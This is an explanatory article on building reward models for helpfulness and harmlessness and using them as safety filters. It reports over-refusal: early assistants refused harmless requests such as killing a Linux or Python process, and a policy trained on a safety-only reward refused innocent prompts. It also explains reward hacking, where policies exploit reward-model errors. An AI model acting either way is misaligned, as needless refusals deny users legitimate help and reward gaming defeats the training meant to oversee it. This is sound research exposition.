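# Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness: building them, training with them, and using them as separate safety components

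## What reward models are and where they sit in an AI system

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. To train an AI assistant, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and use a learning algorithm to adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers have often wanted the scores to capture both helpfulness, roughly whether an answer does what the user needs, and harmlessness, roughly whether it avoids doing damage, though the two can conflict.

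A reward model is one kind of scorer, meaning any model that rates another model's output. Other scorers include judges, which are language models that grade answers by following written instructions, and guard classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe.

### From preference pairs to a score

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is the user's prompt and the action is a complete answer, which the policy writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the policy answer many prompts and update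 it using the reward model's scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

The judgements usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the annotator preferred. Training on these pairs is called pairwise training, as opposed to pointwise training, which uses a label on each single answer, such as safe or unsafe. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number, a scalar, which scores the answer as a whole. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method, though the labels may now come from a carefully prompted language model as well as from people.

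A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 3.1 and B scores 2.4. The difference is 0.7, e^−0.7 is about 0.50, and 1 divided by 1.50 is about 0.67, so the reward model predicts a 67% chance that the annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is about 0.40 if the annotator picked A and 1.10 if the annotator picked B. Lowering the loss over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

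The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 103.1 and 102.4 would also give 67%. A score of 3.1 shows that an answer would probably be preferred to one scoring 2.4, but it does not by itself show that the answer is good or safe.

### The training objective

Once they have a reward model, developers train the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

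average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

In the first term, x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the answer's score. On its own, this term favours any answer that scores highly, including answers that no annotator would like. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the second term is included because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more useful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk in the reward model's training gave them high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) also cites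 earlier experiments in which maximising reward directly made the answers worse.

The second term is the drift penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from which training started. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing that answer to the starting model's. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become a thousand times more likely than the starting model to write answer A, the logarithm is about 6.9 and the penalty is 0.69 points. If B's probability has not changed, this almost cancels A's lead of 0.7. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but gives the optimiser less room to increase reward.

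The penalty applies to every departure from the starting model, whether or not the departure exploits an error in the reward model. Developers have also differed a good deal in how much they rely on it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient to only 0.001. The drift in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

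### Helpfulness and harmlessness

That 2022 project, at the AI company Anthropic, is also where much of the field's working notion of helpfulness and harmlessness comes from. Bai and colleagues did not try to define either word. They mostly let their crowdworkers interpret them. What the two words mean in the data therefore depends on the task. In one, a crowdworker chatted with a model, asked for help with something, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the other, the crowdworker did red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Red-teamers tried to get help with something like planning a bank robbery, or to draw out toxic language, and at each turn they chose the more harmful reply. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold.)

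The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. When the team began vetting its crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The public version of this dataset, HH-RLHF, is still widely used. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that it had over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and that developers had used it to train more than 501 publicly available reward models. Many public reward models therefore still reflect, in some form, the intuitions of a few dozen people in 2022.

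Tanwar and Atanasova give an example of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicting. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, another on the harmlessness half, and a third on both. Each model then scored two answers to an email request, one informative and one a refusal. The harmlessness model scored the refusal higher, as if the request were a breach of privacy. The helpfulness model and the model trained on both scored the informative answer higher, though the model trained on both gave it a lower score than the helpfulness model did. Neither specialised model seems broken, since each reproduced the kind of preference found in its half of the data.

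Bai and colleagues had already measured the conflict. A reward model they trained on one goal alone did far worse than chance at predicting choices on the other. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a result well below that means that what the model learned from the first goal made its predictions on the second worse.

The same tension appeared in the policies. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This resembles over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have answered safely. Bai and colleagues traced the behaviour to how easily a policy could score well on harmlessness. It could do very well on red-teaming prompts by doing little more than recognising harmful requests and declining them, while helpful answers take real skill. Their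 data made the problem worse. Red-teamers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the comparisons contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but very few of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Over-refusal became a public complaint in 2023. Lambert recalls early chat models that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) because of the word "kill". He warns against blaming RLHF itself, because the training data followed guidelines that people had chosen and the refusals also depended on deployment settings such as the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

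According to Lambert, such refusals have become less prominent as the industry settled on a narrower set of harms, and RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Bai and colleagues' results come from 2022 models of up to 52 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how often current assistants refuse. The conflict between preferences for helpfulness and for harmlessness persists, at least in the small reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained in 2026.

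### Four places for a scorer

Another request from 2023 helps show where scorers can sit in a system. A user asked how to kill all the Python processes on an Ubuntu server. Lambert quotes the reply from Claude 2.1, Anthropic's assistant at the time, which apologised and declined to recommend harm to "processes or systems".

A reward model can affect how the policy answers this request through training. The policy answers many similar prompts during training, and the reward model's scores for those answers change the policy's weights. If the reward model tends to give low scores to anything containing the word "kill", the policy will tend to refuse. The reward model is no longer part of the system when the user sends the request, so it affects the answer only through those weights.

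The second place is at run time, after the policy writes an answer and before the user sees it. The system can sample several answers, score each one, and return the highest-scoring, a procedure called best-of-n. For example, the scorer might choose among a refusal, a command that stops every Python process, and the same command with a warning to check first what is running. This procedure doesn't change any weights, and it can only return an answer that the policy was able to write.

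A filter takes the one answer that the system is about to send and decides whether to let it through. This is the usual job of a guard classifier. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes such models as a way for providers to enforce safety policies at run time, and separates the task of checking whether the user's request is unsafe from that of checking whether the response is unsafe given the request. A filter that reacts to single words could block the policy model's good answer to the Python question, and the user would experience this as over-refusal.

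The fourth place exists only if the assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools. In the simple loop Lambert describes, the model writes a tool call, a program outside the model runs it as soon as it arrives, and the result goes back into the model's context. This repeats until the model has no more calls to make. A reviewer would check each call before the program runs it. Suppose the user asks the agent to stop the processes itself. The reviewer then has to score a command, and the right score depends on facts outside the conversation. The command is harmless on an idle test machine but could be disastrous on a server that runs a hospital's bookings.

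A scorer that developers built for the first place might also work in the other three. Reusing it is attractive because it already exists and the interface hardly changes, with text going in and a number coming out. By 2022, Bai and colleagues were using a single kind of reward model in two places. They trained with it, and they also used it to pick the best of several samples, most often 16, when producing answers for crowdworkers to compare. They suggested that it could also filter out known types of bad behaviour, and they had some evidence for this. On Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside collection of conversations in which each AI reply is labelled harmful or not harmful, the harmful replies received significantly lower scores.

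The Bradley-Terry formula also gives one reason to doubt that a reward model will work well as a filter. Pairwise training prepares a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, which is what a selector does. A filter has only one answer and needs a cut-off, but the formula doesn't determine where the cut-off should be or guarantee that a score of 3.1 means the same thing on two different prompts. A filter needs something closer to calibration. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) calls a reward model calibrated when its scores work as probabilities, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are good.

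Reward models can also misjudge text that differs from their training data. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a human-written item about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent but wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. The team suggested that this may have happened because the training pairs contained only model-written answers, so the human-written item was unlike anything in the training data. Tool calls differ from chat replies even more than human-written answers differ from model-written ones.

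The third worry is that training a policy against a scorer pushes it toward answers the scorer overrates. If the same scorer is then used as the filter, it will tend to pass those answers. A separate scorer trained on different data might make different mistakes.

Training can also use a classifier built as a filter. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), the reward for an answer is its helpfulness score plus the distance between 0.5 and a guard classifier's estimated probability that the answer is safe. An answer with a probability of 0.98 or 0.02 gets a bonus of 0.48. This is meant to keep the policy away from borderline cases, where the guard is least reliable. Because a plainly unsafe answer gets the same bonus as a plainly safe one, the method makes sense only if a working filter blocks the unsafe answers.

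## One reward model for both goals, or a separate one for each

A developer who wants a policy to be both helpful and harmless has to decide early on whether a single reward model should learn both goals. The simplest option is to pool the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and train one network that returns one score. Anthropic did this in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that a model can be harmless just by refusing to help, so the team wanted its scorer to predict both. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta instead trained two networks, one per goal, and combined their scores. A compromise is one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head is a small layer that reads the same internal state, so the heads share nearly all of the network's computation, but each can learn from its own labels.

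The choice also matters when a reward model is used outside training, for example as a safety filter. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, both average 0.5. The filter should block A and allow B, but to do that it needs a separate harmlessness score, which a single-score model doesn't produce.

### What small models lose by learning both goals

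The most detailed comparison comes from Tanwar and Atanasova. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model from each, using three random seeds per type, for a total of 54 reward models. They tested these on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, in which the reward model has to score a good answer above one or more bad ones. Seventeen chat and reasoning tasks counted as helpfulness, and eight safety tasks as harmlessness.

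Their main measure is behavioural retention. It takes all the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models gets right, and asks what fraction of them the mixed model also gets right:

retention = |mixed ∩ (helpful ∪ harmless)| / |helpful ∪ harmless|

Each name stands for the set of items that the model scores correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It was high for ordinary instruction following (0.96 on one such set) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but fell to 0.24 on two sets from LLMBar, a test in which the bad answer often looks better than the good one. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviours but degrades finer ones.

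These averages probably make mixing look worse than it is. The denominator counts every item that either specialist gets right, a score the two could reach only if the right one were always chosen for each item. On one of the two LLMBar sets, the harmless-only models were right on 74% of items and the helpful-only models on 23%. The denominator therefore covers at least 74% of the set, so the helpful-only models' own retention could be at most about 0.32. Averaged over all 17 helpfulness tasks, the helpful-only models were right 51% of the time and the mixed models 50%.

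It is also unclear why the harmless-only models did so well on LLMBar. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust to misleading answers. But on two sets of ordinary instructions, the same models chose the better answer only 16% to 18% of the time, far below chance. They may give lower scores to any answer that looks helpful, which is correct when the worse answer is the one that looks helpful.

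The mixed models show a real loss of accuracy on the harmlessness tasks. The table gives average accuracy on dangerous requests and on XSTest, which includes both unsafe requests and safe ones that contain alarming words, like the earlier question about killing a Python process.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests (refusal is right) | XSTest (refusal is right) | XSTest (answering is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
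| Harmless-only | 96% | 99% | 6% |
| Helpful-only | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| Mixed | 42% | 86% | 64% |

As a group, the mixed models scored compliance above refusal on more than half of the dangerous requests, and even the 1.7-billion-parameter version got only 69% of them right. The harmless-only models have a different problem as a safety component, which is that they have hardly learned to tell requests that call for refusal from those that call for an answer. They give the refusal the higher score nearly every time, so they are right on 99% of the first kind and only 6% of the second. With the two XSTest columns weighted equally, the harmless-only models average 52%, the helpful-only models 51%, and the mixed models 75%.

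Separating the scorers therefore moves the conflict to the step that combines their scores. For both the request for help with a bank robbery and the Python question, the helpful-only model will probably score the answer higher, while the harmless-only model will probably score the refusal higher. Adding the scores gives the right result on both requests only if the harmless-only model favors refusal by a much larger margin for the robbery than for the Python question. Accuracy figures don't measure these margins, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not test a rule for combining the scores. Any such rule has to distinguish between the two kinds of request, which the mixed model already did moderately well.

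The data is probably part of the problem. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF comes from red-teaming, so it has few requests that it would be wrong to refuse. A separate harmlessness model also trained on many harmless requests might do much better than 6%.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the networks for the cause of the conflict. A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text. For each reward model, they ranked the neurons by average activation on that model's kind of data and selected the top 10%. They then set those neurons' activations to zero and repeated the tests.

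Removing the top neurons from the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The paper interprets these neurons as promoting one goal and suppressing the other. But at least part of the effect could arise because a damaged model guesses more, which raises accuracy wherever it started below chance. After the removal, the harmless-only models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest cases that call for refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that call for an answer, so both figures moved toward 50%.

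The results for shared neurons are harder to explain away. The top neurons of the helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the shared fraction of all neurons on either list. Random draws with the same number of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30%. Removing the shared neurons from a mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, whereas removing those that were on only one list never lowered scores by more than 1.2. An overlap of 50% makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, which doesn't seem enough to explain the larger drops.

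Tanwar and Atanasova's last experiment tested whether shared neurons function the same way for both goals. It used activation patching, which overwrites some of one network's activations with those of another. They ran the mixed model with the shared neurons' activations copied from the helpful-only model, then again with activations copied from the harmless-only model. A task scored +1 if both swaps moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. The same neurons seem to serve the two goals in incompatible ways, so a mixed model has to compromise between them. The evidence is thin, though, because the harmlessness average covers just eight tasks and the average on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04.

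If the mixed model does worse because the two goals compete for the same neurons, a larger network might have more room for both. The SmolLM2 results fit this explanation. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the mixed model trailed the specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million, and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 results do not fit it, since the mixed model based on the largest GPT-2 also trailed by about 6 points.

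Bai and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes in 2022. When they multiplied the weight on harmlessness comparisons by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggested that a large mixed model might first classify the request as reasonable or harmful and then score the answer accordingly. They also found that the conflict was fairly specific to these two goals. Large reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation comparisons did as well on each as models trained separately. These results make it risky to apply Tanwar and Atanasova's numbers, which come from small models in only two families, to reward models with many billions of parameters.

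### One network with several outputs

A network with several heads can keep the two scores apart and still learn how to weigh them. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, built one for assistants that handle images as well as text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2. It also chose how much each goal should count for the request in question, for example all the weight on helpfulness for a plainly practical question, or half on each for a neutral one. The reward model has three outputs: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, and a weighted score that serves as the reward in training. Its loss joins a ranking term to an absolute-score term:

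loss = (1 − λ) × ranking loss + λ × squared error

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, and it applies only to the weighted score. The squared error compares all three outputs with their labels. If the labels are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the network returns 1.5, −0.5 and 0.7, the error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each term counts. The squared error ties the scores to a fixed scale, so a harmlessness score of −1 can be interpreted without comparing it with another response's score, which is not possible with ranking alone.

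Wen and colleagues compared this design with two others on the same 7-billion-parameter base. A network with one output agreed with the labels' overall preference on 79.1% of clearly separated pairs. A sequential version, in which they trained and froze the two goal heads before training a small network to combine their outputs, reached 85.5%. This design, which learned everything together, reached 96.3%.

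They attribute the sequential version's shortfall to errors passed on from the frozen heads, but those errors can't explain all of it. The heads were only 2 points less accurate on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, while the final score was 11 points worse. A more likely cause is that the combining network received only the two scores, although the right weights depended on the request. Two independent reward models joined by a fixed formula would have the same problem.

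Wen and colleagues did not test two independent networks. Their one-output model also had less information to learn from than the others, because it was trained without the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The accuracy figures measure agreement with how GPT-4o balanced the two goals, and that balance may not be a good one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, compared separate networks with a shared one, though for attributes such as correctness and verbosity instead of harmlessness. They trained one reward model on preference pairs and another on attribute scores, then added the two models' outputs. When they used the sum to pick the best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weaker. Training both as heads on one network removed the problem. In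 one setting with a 7-billion-parameter base, sharing a network also raised the attribute scorer's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9%.

This is probably the best recent evidence for a shared network, but it may not carry over to harmlessness. The accompanying proof assumes that answers with high attribute scores tend to be the ones people prefer. That is reasonable for correctness, but the below-chance results of Bai and colleagues are evidence against it for helpfulness and harmlessness. Using several heads also does not always help. In tests of how well reward models capture varied preferences, *MiCRo* (2025) reports 74.4% for the best head on a shared base and 76.3% for an ordinary single-score model, though the paper's own mixture of heads beat both.

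One network can also produce several scores if its input specifies which kind of preference to apply. The reward model in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) takes a different system prompt for each kind of preference, so one model can replace several. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) tested a related idea in image generation and found that a single conditioned model was about as accurate as specialist models trained for each quality. These results suggest that separate scores don't require separate networks, though neither is specifically about helpfulness and harmlessness.

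### Evidence from trained policies

A more accurate reward model matters only if it leads to a better policy, and few experiments have tested how the choice between one reward model and two affects the policy. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering it. They first rewarded it only for safety, and only on harmful prompts. The policy soon stopped reasoning and refused harmless requests as well. Nothing in the reward discouraged blanket apologies or blank replies, since both are safe responses to a harmful prompt such as a question about Molotov cocktails.

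To address this, Kim and colleagues added harmless prompts and split the reward. A moderation classifier scored answers to harmful prompts for safety, and a general preference model scored answers to harmless ones. They also tried using the preference model for both. They describe the split version as more effective, but its advantage is narrower than that suggests. When they plotted resistance to attacks against willingness to answer safe questions, the two approaches lay on nearly the same curve. Splitting the reward gave them more control over where they landed on that curve, including access to points with greater safety and more refusals, but there was little sign that it improved the balance at any given point.

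The split also depended on knowing beforehand which prompts were harmful. Each prompt's label determined which goal applied, so no scorer had to balance the two. This can work in training, where developers choose the prompts, but at run time the system would need another way to sort requests.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found a clearer advantage for separation. Its annotators compared the same answers once by overall preference and once with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper trained three policies on each kind of data. When trained on separate judgements, one policy, Alpaca2, beat its starting point 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, compared with 84.3% and 88.6% when trained on the overall preference. The other two policies also did better on both measures with separate judgements, though one gained less than half a point on harmlessness.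 However, the runs with separate judgements used a different training algorithm, which treats harmlessness as a constraint, so the gain may not come from the separation.

### Choosing between them

One argument for separation is that people find it easier to judge helpfulness and harmlessness one at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. This supports collecting separate judgements, which a developer could then use to train two networks or two heads. Separate scores also let the developer change the balance between the goals without collecting new judgements or retraining the scorers.

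Two full networks use more compute, since every answer has to pass through both. Each also makes its own mistakes, which a policy can exploit during training, but these mistakes are less of a problem when they partly cancel. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that training a policy on several combined reward models was steadier than training on one, apparently because the others offset its bad signals. Those reward models covered qualities such as factuality and relevance, which conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

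A harder objection to separate models is that some judgements involve both goals at once. Whether a partial answer to a worrying medical question is better than a refusal depends on who is likely to be asking, how much the answer helps them, and how much harm it could do. A separate helpfulness or harmlessness model isn't trained to weigh the help against the harm. A mixed model or a third, weighted output can at least learn to do this from examples.

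For training alone, a network with separate heads and a learned weighting therefore seems a sensible default, though nobody has yet tested it directly against two full-sized networks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The case for a separate harmlessness network is stronger if the developer also wants to use it as a filter. Heads on one network compute their scores from the same internal state, so text that the network represents badly is likely to make both scores wrong. The heads are also hard to replace one at a time. Retraining the shared network to improve its helpfulness scores can change its harmlessness scores too, so the filter may need a new cut-off.

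## Collecting judgements and training each reward model

A developer needs separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness to train the two reward models, whether they are separate networks or two heads on one network. Researchers at Peking University have published two datasets for this purpose, BeaverTails in 2023 and the larger PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024.

### Two questions about the same answer

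The crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmfulness in others. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected both judgements for the same answers. In one example, a user asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate procedure counts as helpful, because helpfulness covers only the quality, clarity and relevance of the information. It also counts as extremely harmful, and the annotator never has to decide whether the help outweighs the harm.

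Harmlessness applies to the question and answer together. For example, a user might ask which household items would make a bomb. The question is plainly dangerous, but the pair counts as safe if the answer warns against the idea and suggests a "non-explosive bomb" of balloons and cotton. Ji and colleagues call such a pair risk-neutral. A filter that rated each message on its own would reject the question before the model could answer it.

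More than 70 crowdworkers labelled 30,207 question-answer pairs in two stages. They first checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it was risk-neutral in all of them. They then ranked several answers to the same question, with the safety labels attached, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one.

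The team settled on two stages after crowdworkers spent the first two weeks judging safety and ranking the answers in a single pass. The crowdworkers and researchers disagreed so much about what made an answer harmless that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. They disagreed over how far harmlessness should depend on correctness, and over how an assistant should handle sensitive topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. Replacing the single safety question with 14 specific ones raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

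Neither dispute seems to come from carelessness. If a wrong answer is harmful because it is wrong, the harmlessness scorer also has to measure accuracy, so it starts to overlap with the helpfulness scorer. BeaverTails partly addresses this by rule, with one category that includes misinformation about ethics, laws and safety and another that covers controversial topics and politics. The higher agreement shows that crowdworkers had come closer to the researchers' view of harm, but it is weaker evidence that other people would agree with the labels.

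*PKU-SafeRLHF* expanded the list to 19 categories, from cybercrime and human trafficking to copyright and animal abuse. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference judgements, which cover helpfulness and harmlessness both separately and together. Its 28 annotators worked with an AI labeller, which the researchers say made the labels more consistent. But the finer categories overlap more. Labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and annotators did not always apply the categories consistently.

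The annotators also graded each unsafe pair by severity. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm typically affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The privacy examples, from minor to severe, are revealing a friend's contact details, disclosing someone's health records without permission, and leaking millions of people's records. The scale mostly measures how far the harm spreads, so violence that kills one person is only moderate. A filter set to block only severe harm would therefore allow responses that help someone commit a murder.

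The team trained a classifier on these grades, and it correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. The figure for minor harm may be low because the dataset had few examples of it. The classifier's error rates imply that minor cases made up only about 3% of the test set. A developer who wants to treat minor harm leniently would need more examples than this dataset seems to offer.

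A more serious problem with both datasets is that nearly all their prompts seem to be attempts to provoke harmful answers. Ji and colleagues took theirs from red-teaming data. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, under instructions to break one of the safety guidelines. The safe examples are therefore mostly good answers to provocative prompts. As with the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a developer would probably need to add many innocent requests that sound alarming.

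### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built two reward models for a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers. Both have the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 itself, with an added head that outputs a score. DeepSeek trained each for a single pass through its data, but used different data and a different loss for each.

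For helpfulness, DeepSeek used comparisons made by an earlier language model of its own, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by people. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its own answer to the question first, then compare the two candidates with that answer and correct any mistakes in them. The model also had to consider whether the candidates were helpful, relevant and concise. It then gave one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one candidate, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. After filtering, DeepSeek had 66,000 pairs.

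Judges of this kind can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. DeepSeek therefore had the judge compare each pair four times, with the order of the answers chosen at random each time, and averaged the results. Random order stops the bias from consistently favouring the same answer, and averaging smooths out chance variation in the verdicts. Some bias remains with only four random draws. For example, the same answer comes first all four times in one pair out of eight, on average. Showing each order exactly twice would cancel a constant advantage for the first position with the same number of comparisons.

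DeepSeek next discarded every pair whose averaged scores differed by 1 or less. If a significant win is worth 2 points, a slight win 1 and a tie 0, then verdicts of 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the same answer average 1.5, so the pair stays. Four slight wins average exactly 1, so the pair is dropped. This filter reduces label noise, since the choice of preferred answer in a near-tie is close to random and would teach the reward model very little. However, it also means the reward model is never trained on close calls. During policy training, the policy generates 16 answers to each question, many of which are likely to be about equally good, and the reward model has to rank them using what it learned from easier comparisons.

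The last precaution is against length bias. Judges often favour longer answers, and a reward model can learn this preference from them. DeepSeek kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset, so that a reward model couldn't lower its loss much by scoring length alone. Because this balance is across the whole dataset, length could still predict the winner within a topic. For example, longer answers might win for stories and lose for factual questions, a pattern that may be reasonable for the model to learn.

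These steps don't correct errors that DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently. If it overrates a confident tone, it will do so in all four comparisons, perhaps by a wide enough margin for the pair to pass the filter. The policy was also trained from the same base model as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes. DeepSeek saw the policy exploit the helpfulness model's errors during training.

The safety data consists of 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek trained the safety model on these labels pointwise, so it scores each answer on its own. Position bias can't arise with only one answer, but length bias can. Refusals are usually short and dangerous instructions are usually long, so a scorer could get many labels right by treating length as a sign of danger. DeepSeek describes balancing lengths only for the helpfulness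 pairs. If the safety data had this pattern, the scorer might rate long, harmless answers too low and short, dangerous ones too high, such as an answer that names the one ingredient a user was missing.

### The missing zero

The choice between pairwise and pointwise training also determines what a score means. Pairwise scores can all shift by a constant without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss, and for a filter the important point is that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Define a new scorer

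r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt, so for any pair A and B

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The new scorer predicts the same preferences and has the same loss on every pair, whatever values c(x) takes. Pairwise data therefore can't determine which of the two scorers the developer gets. The table below uses invented scores, with c(x) set to 3 for the request for help with a bank robbery and 0 for the Python question.

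| Request | Answer | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | Refusal | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Bank robbery | Working plan | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Python processes | Correct command | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Python processes | Refusal | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With either scorer, the refusal scores 3 points higher than the robbery plan and the correct command scores 2 points higher than the needless refusal, so the losses are about 0.05 and 0.13. With r, a filter that blocks everything below zero stops the plan and allows the command. With r′, the plan scores higher than the command, so any cut-off low enough to allow the command also allows the plan.

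In practice, the constants are not completely arbitrary. The same weights produce the scores for all prompts, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants. That may be why Bai and colleagues' pairwise models gave lower scores, on average, to harmful replies in an outside dataset. But the training loss doesn't keep the constants equal, and they seem most likely to differ when someone has designed a prompt to be unusual.

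A developer who has only a pairwise scorer can remove c(x) by scoring a standard refusal to the same prompt and subtracting that score. The refusal gives the filter a reference point, but the developer must still decide how far below it a response's harmlessness score may fall. A good answer to an innocent question may well score lower than a refusal.

Pointwise training supplies a zero directly. Let f(x, y) be the score, and let s be +1 if the answer's label is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. The usual loss for a single answer is

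loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−s × f(x, y))) )

Here the loss depends on each score separately, so a constant added to every score does not cancel out. If the robbery refusal scores 2 and the plan scores −1, their losses are 0.13 and 0.31. Adding 3 to both scores lowers the refusal's loss to 0.01 but raises the plan's to 2.13, so training pushes the scores back down. On every prompt, a score of zero corresponds to an estimated 50% probability that the answer is safe.

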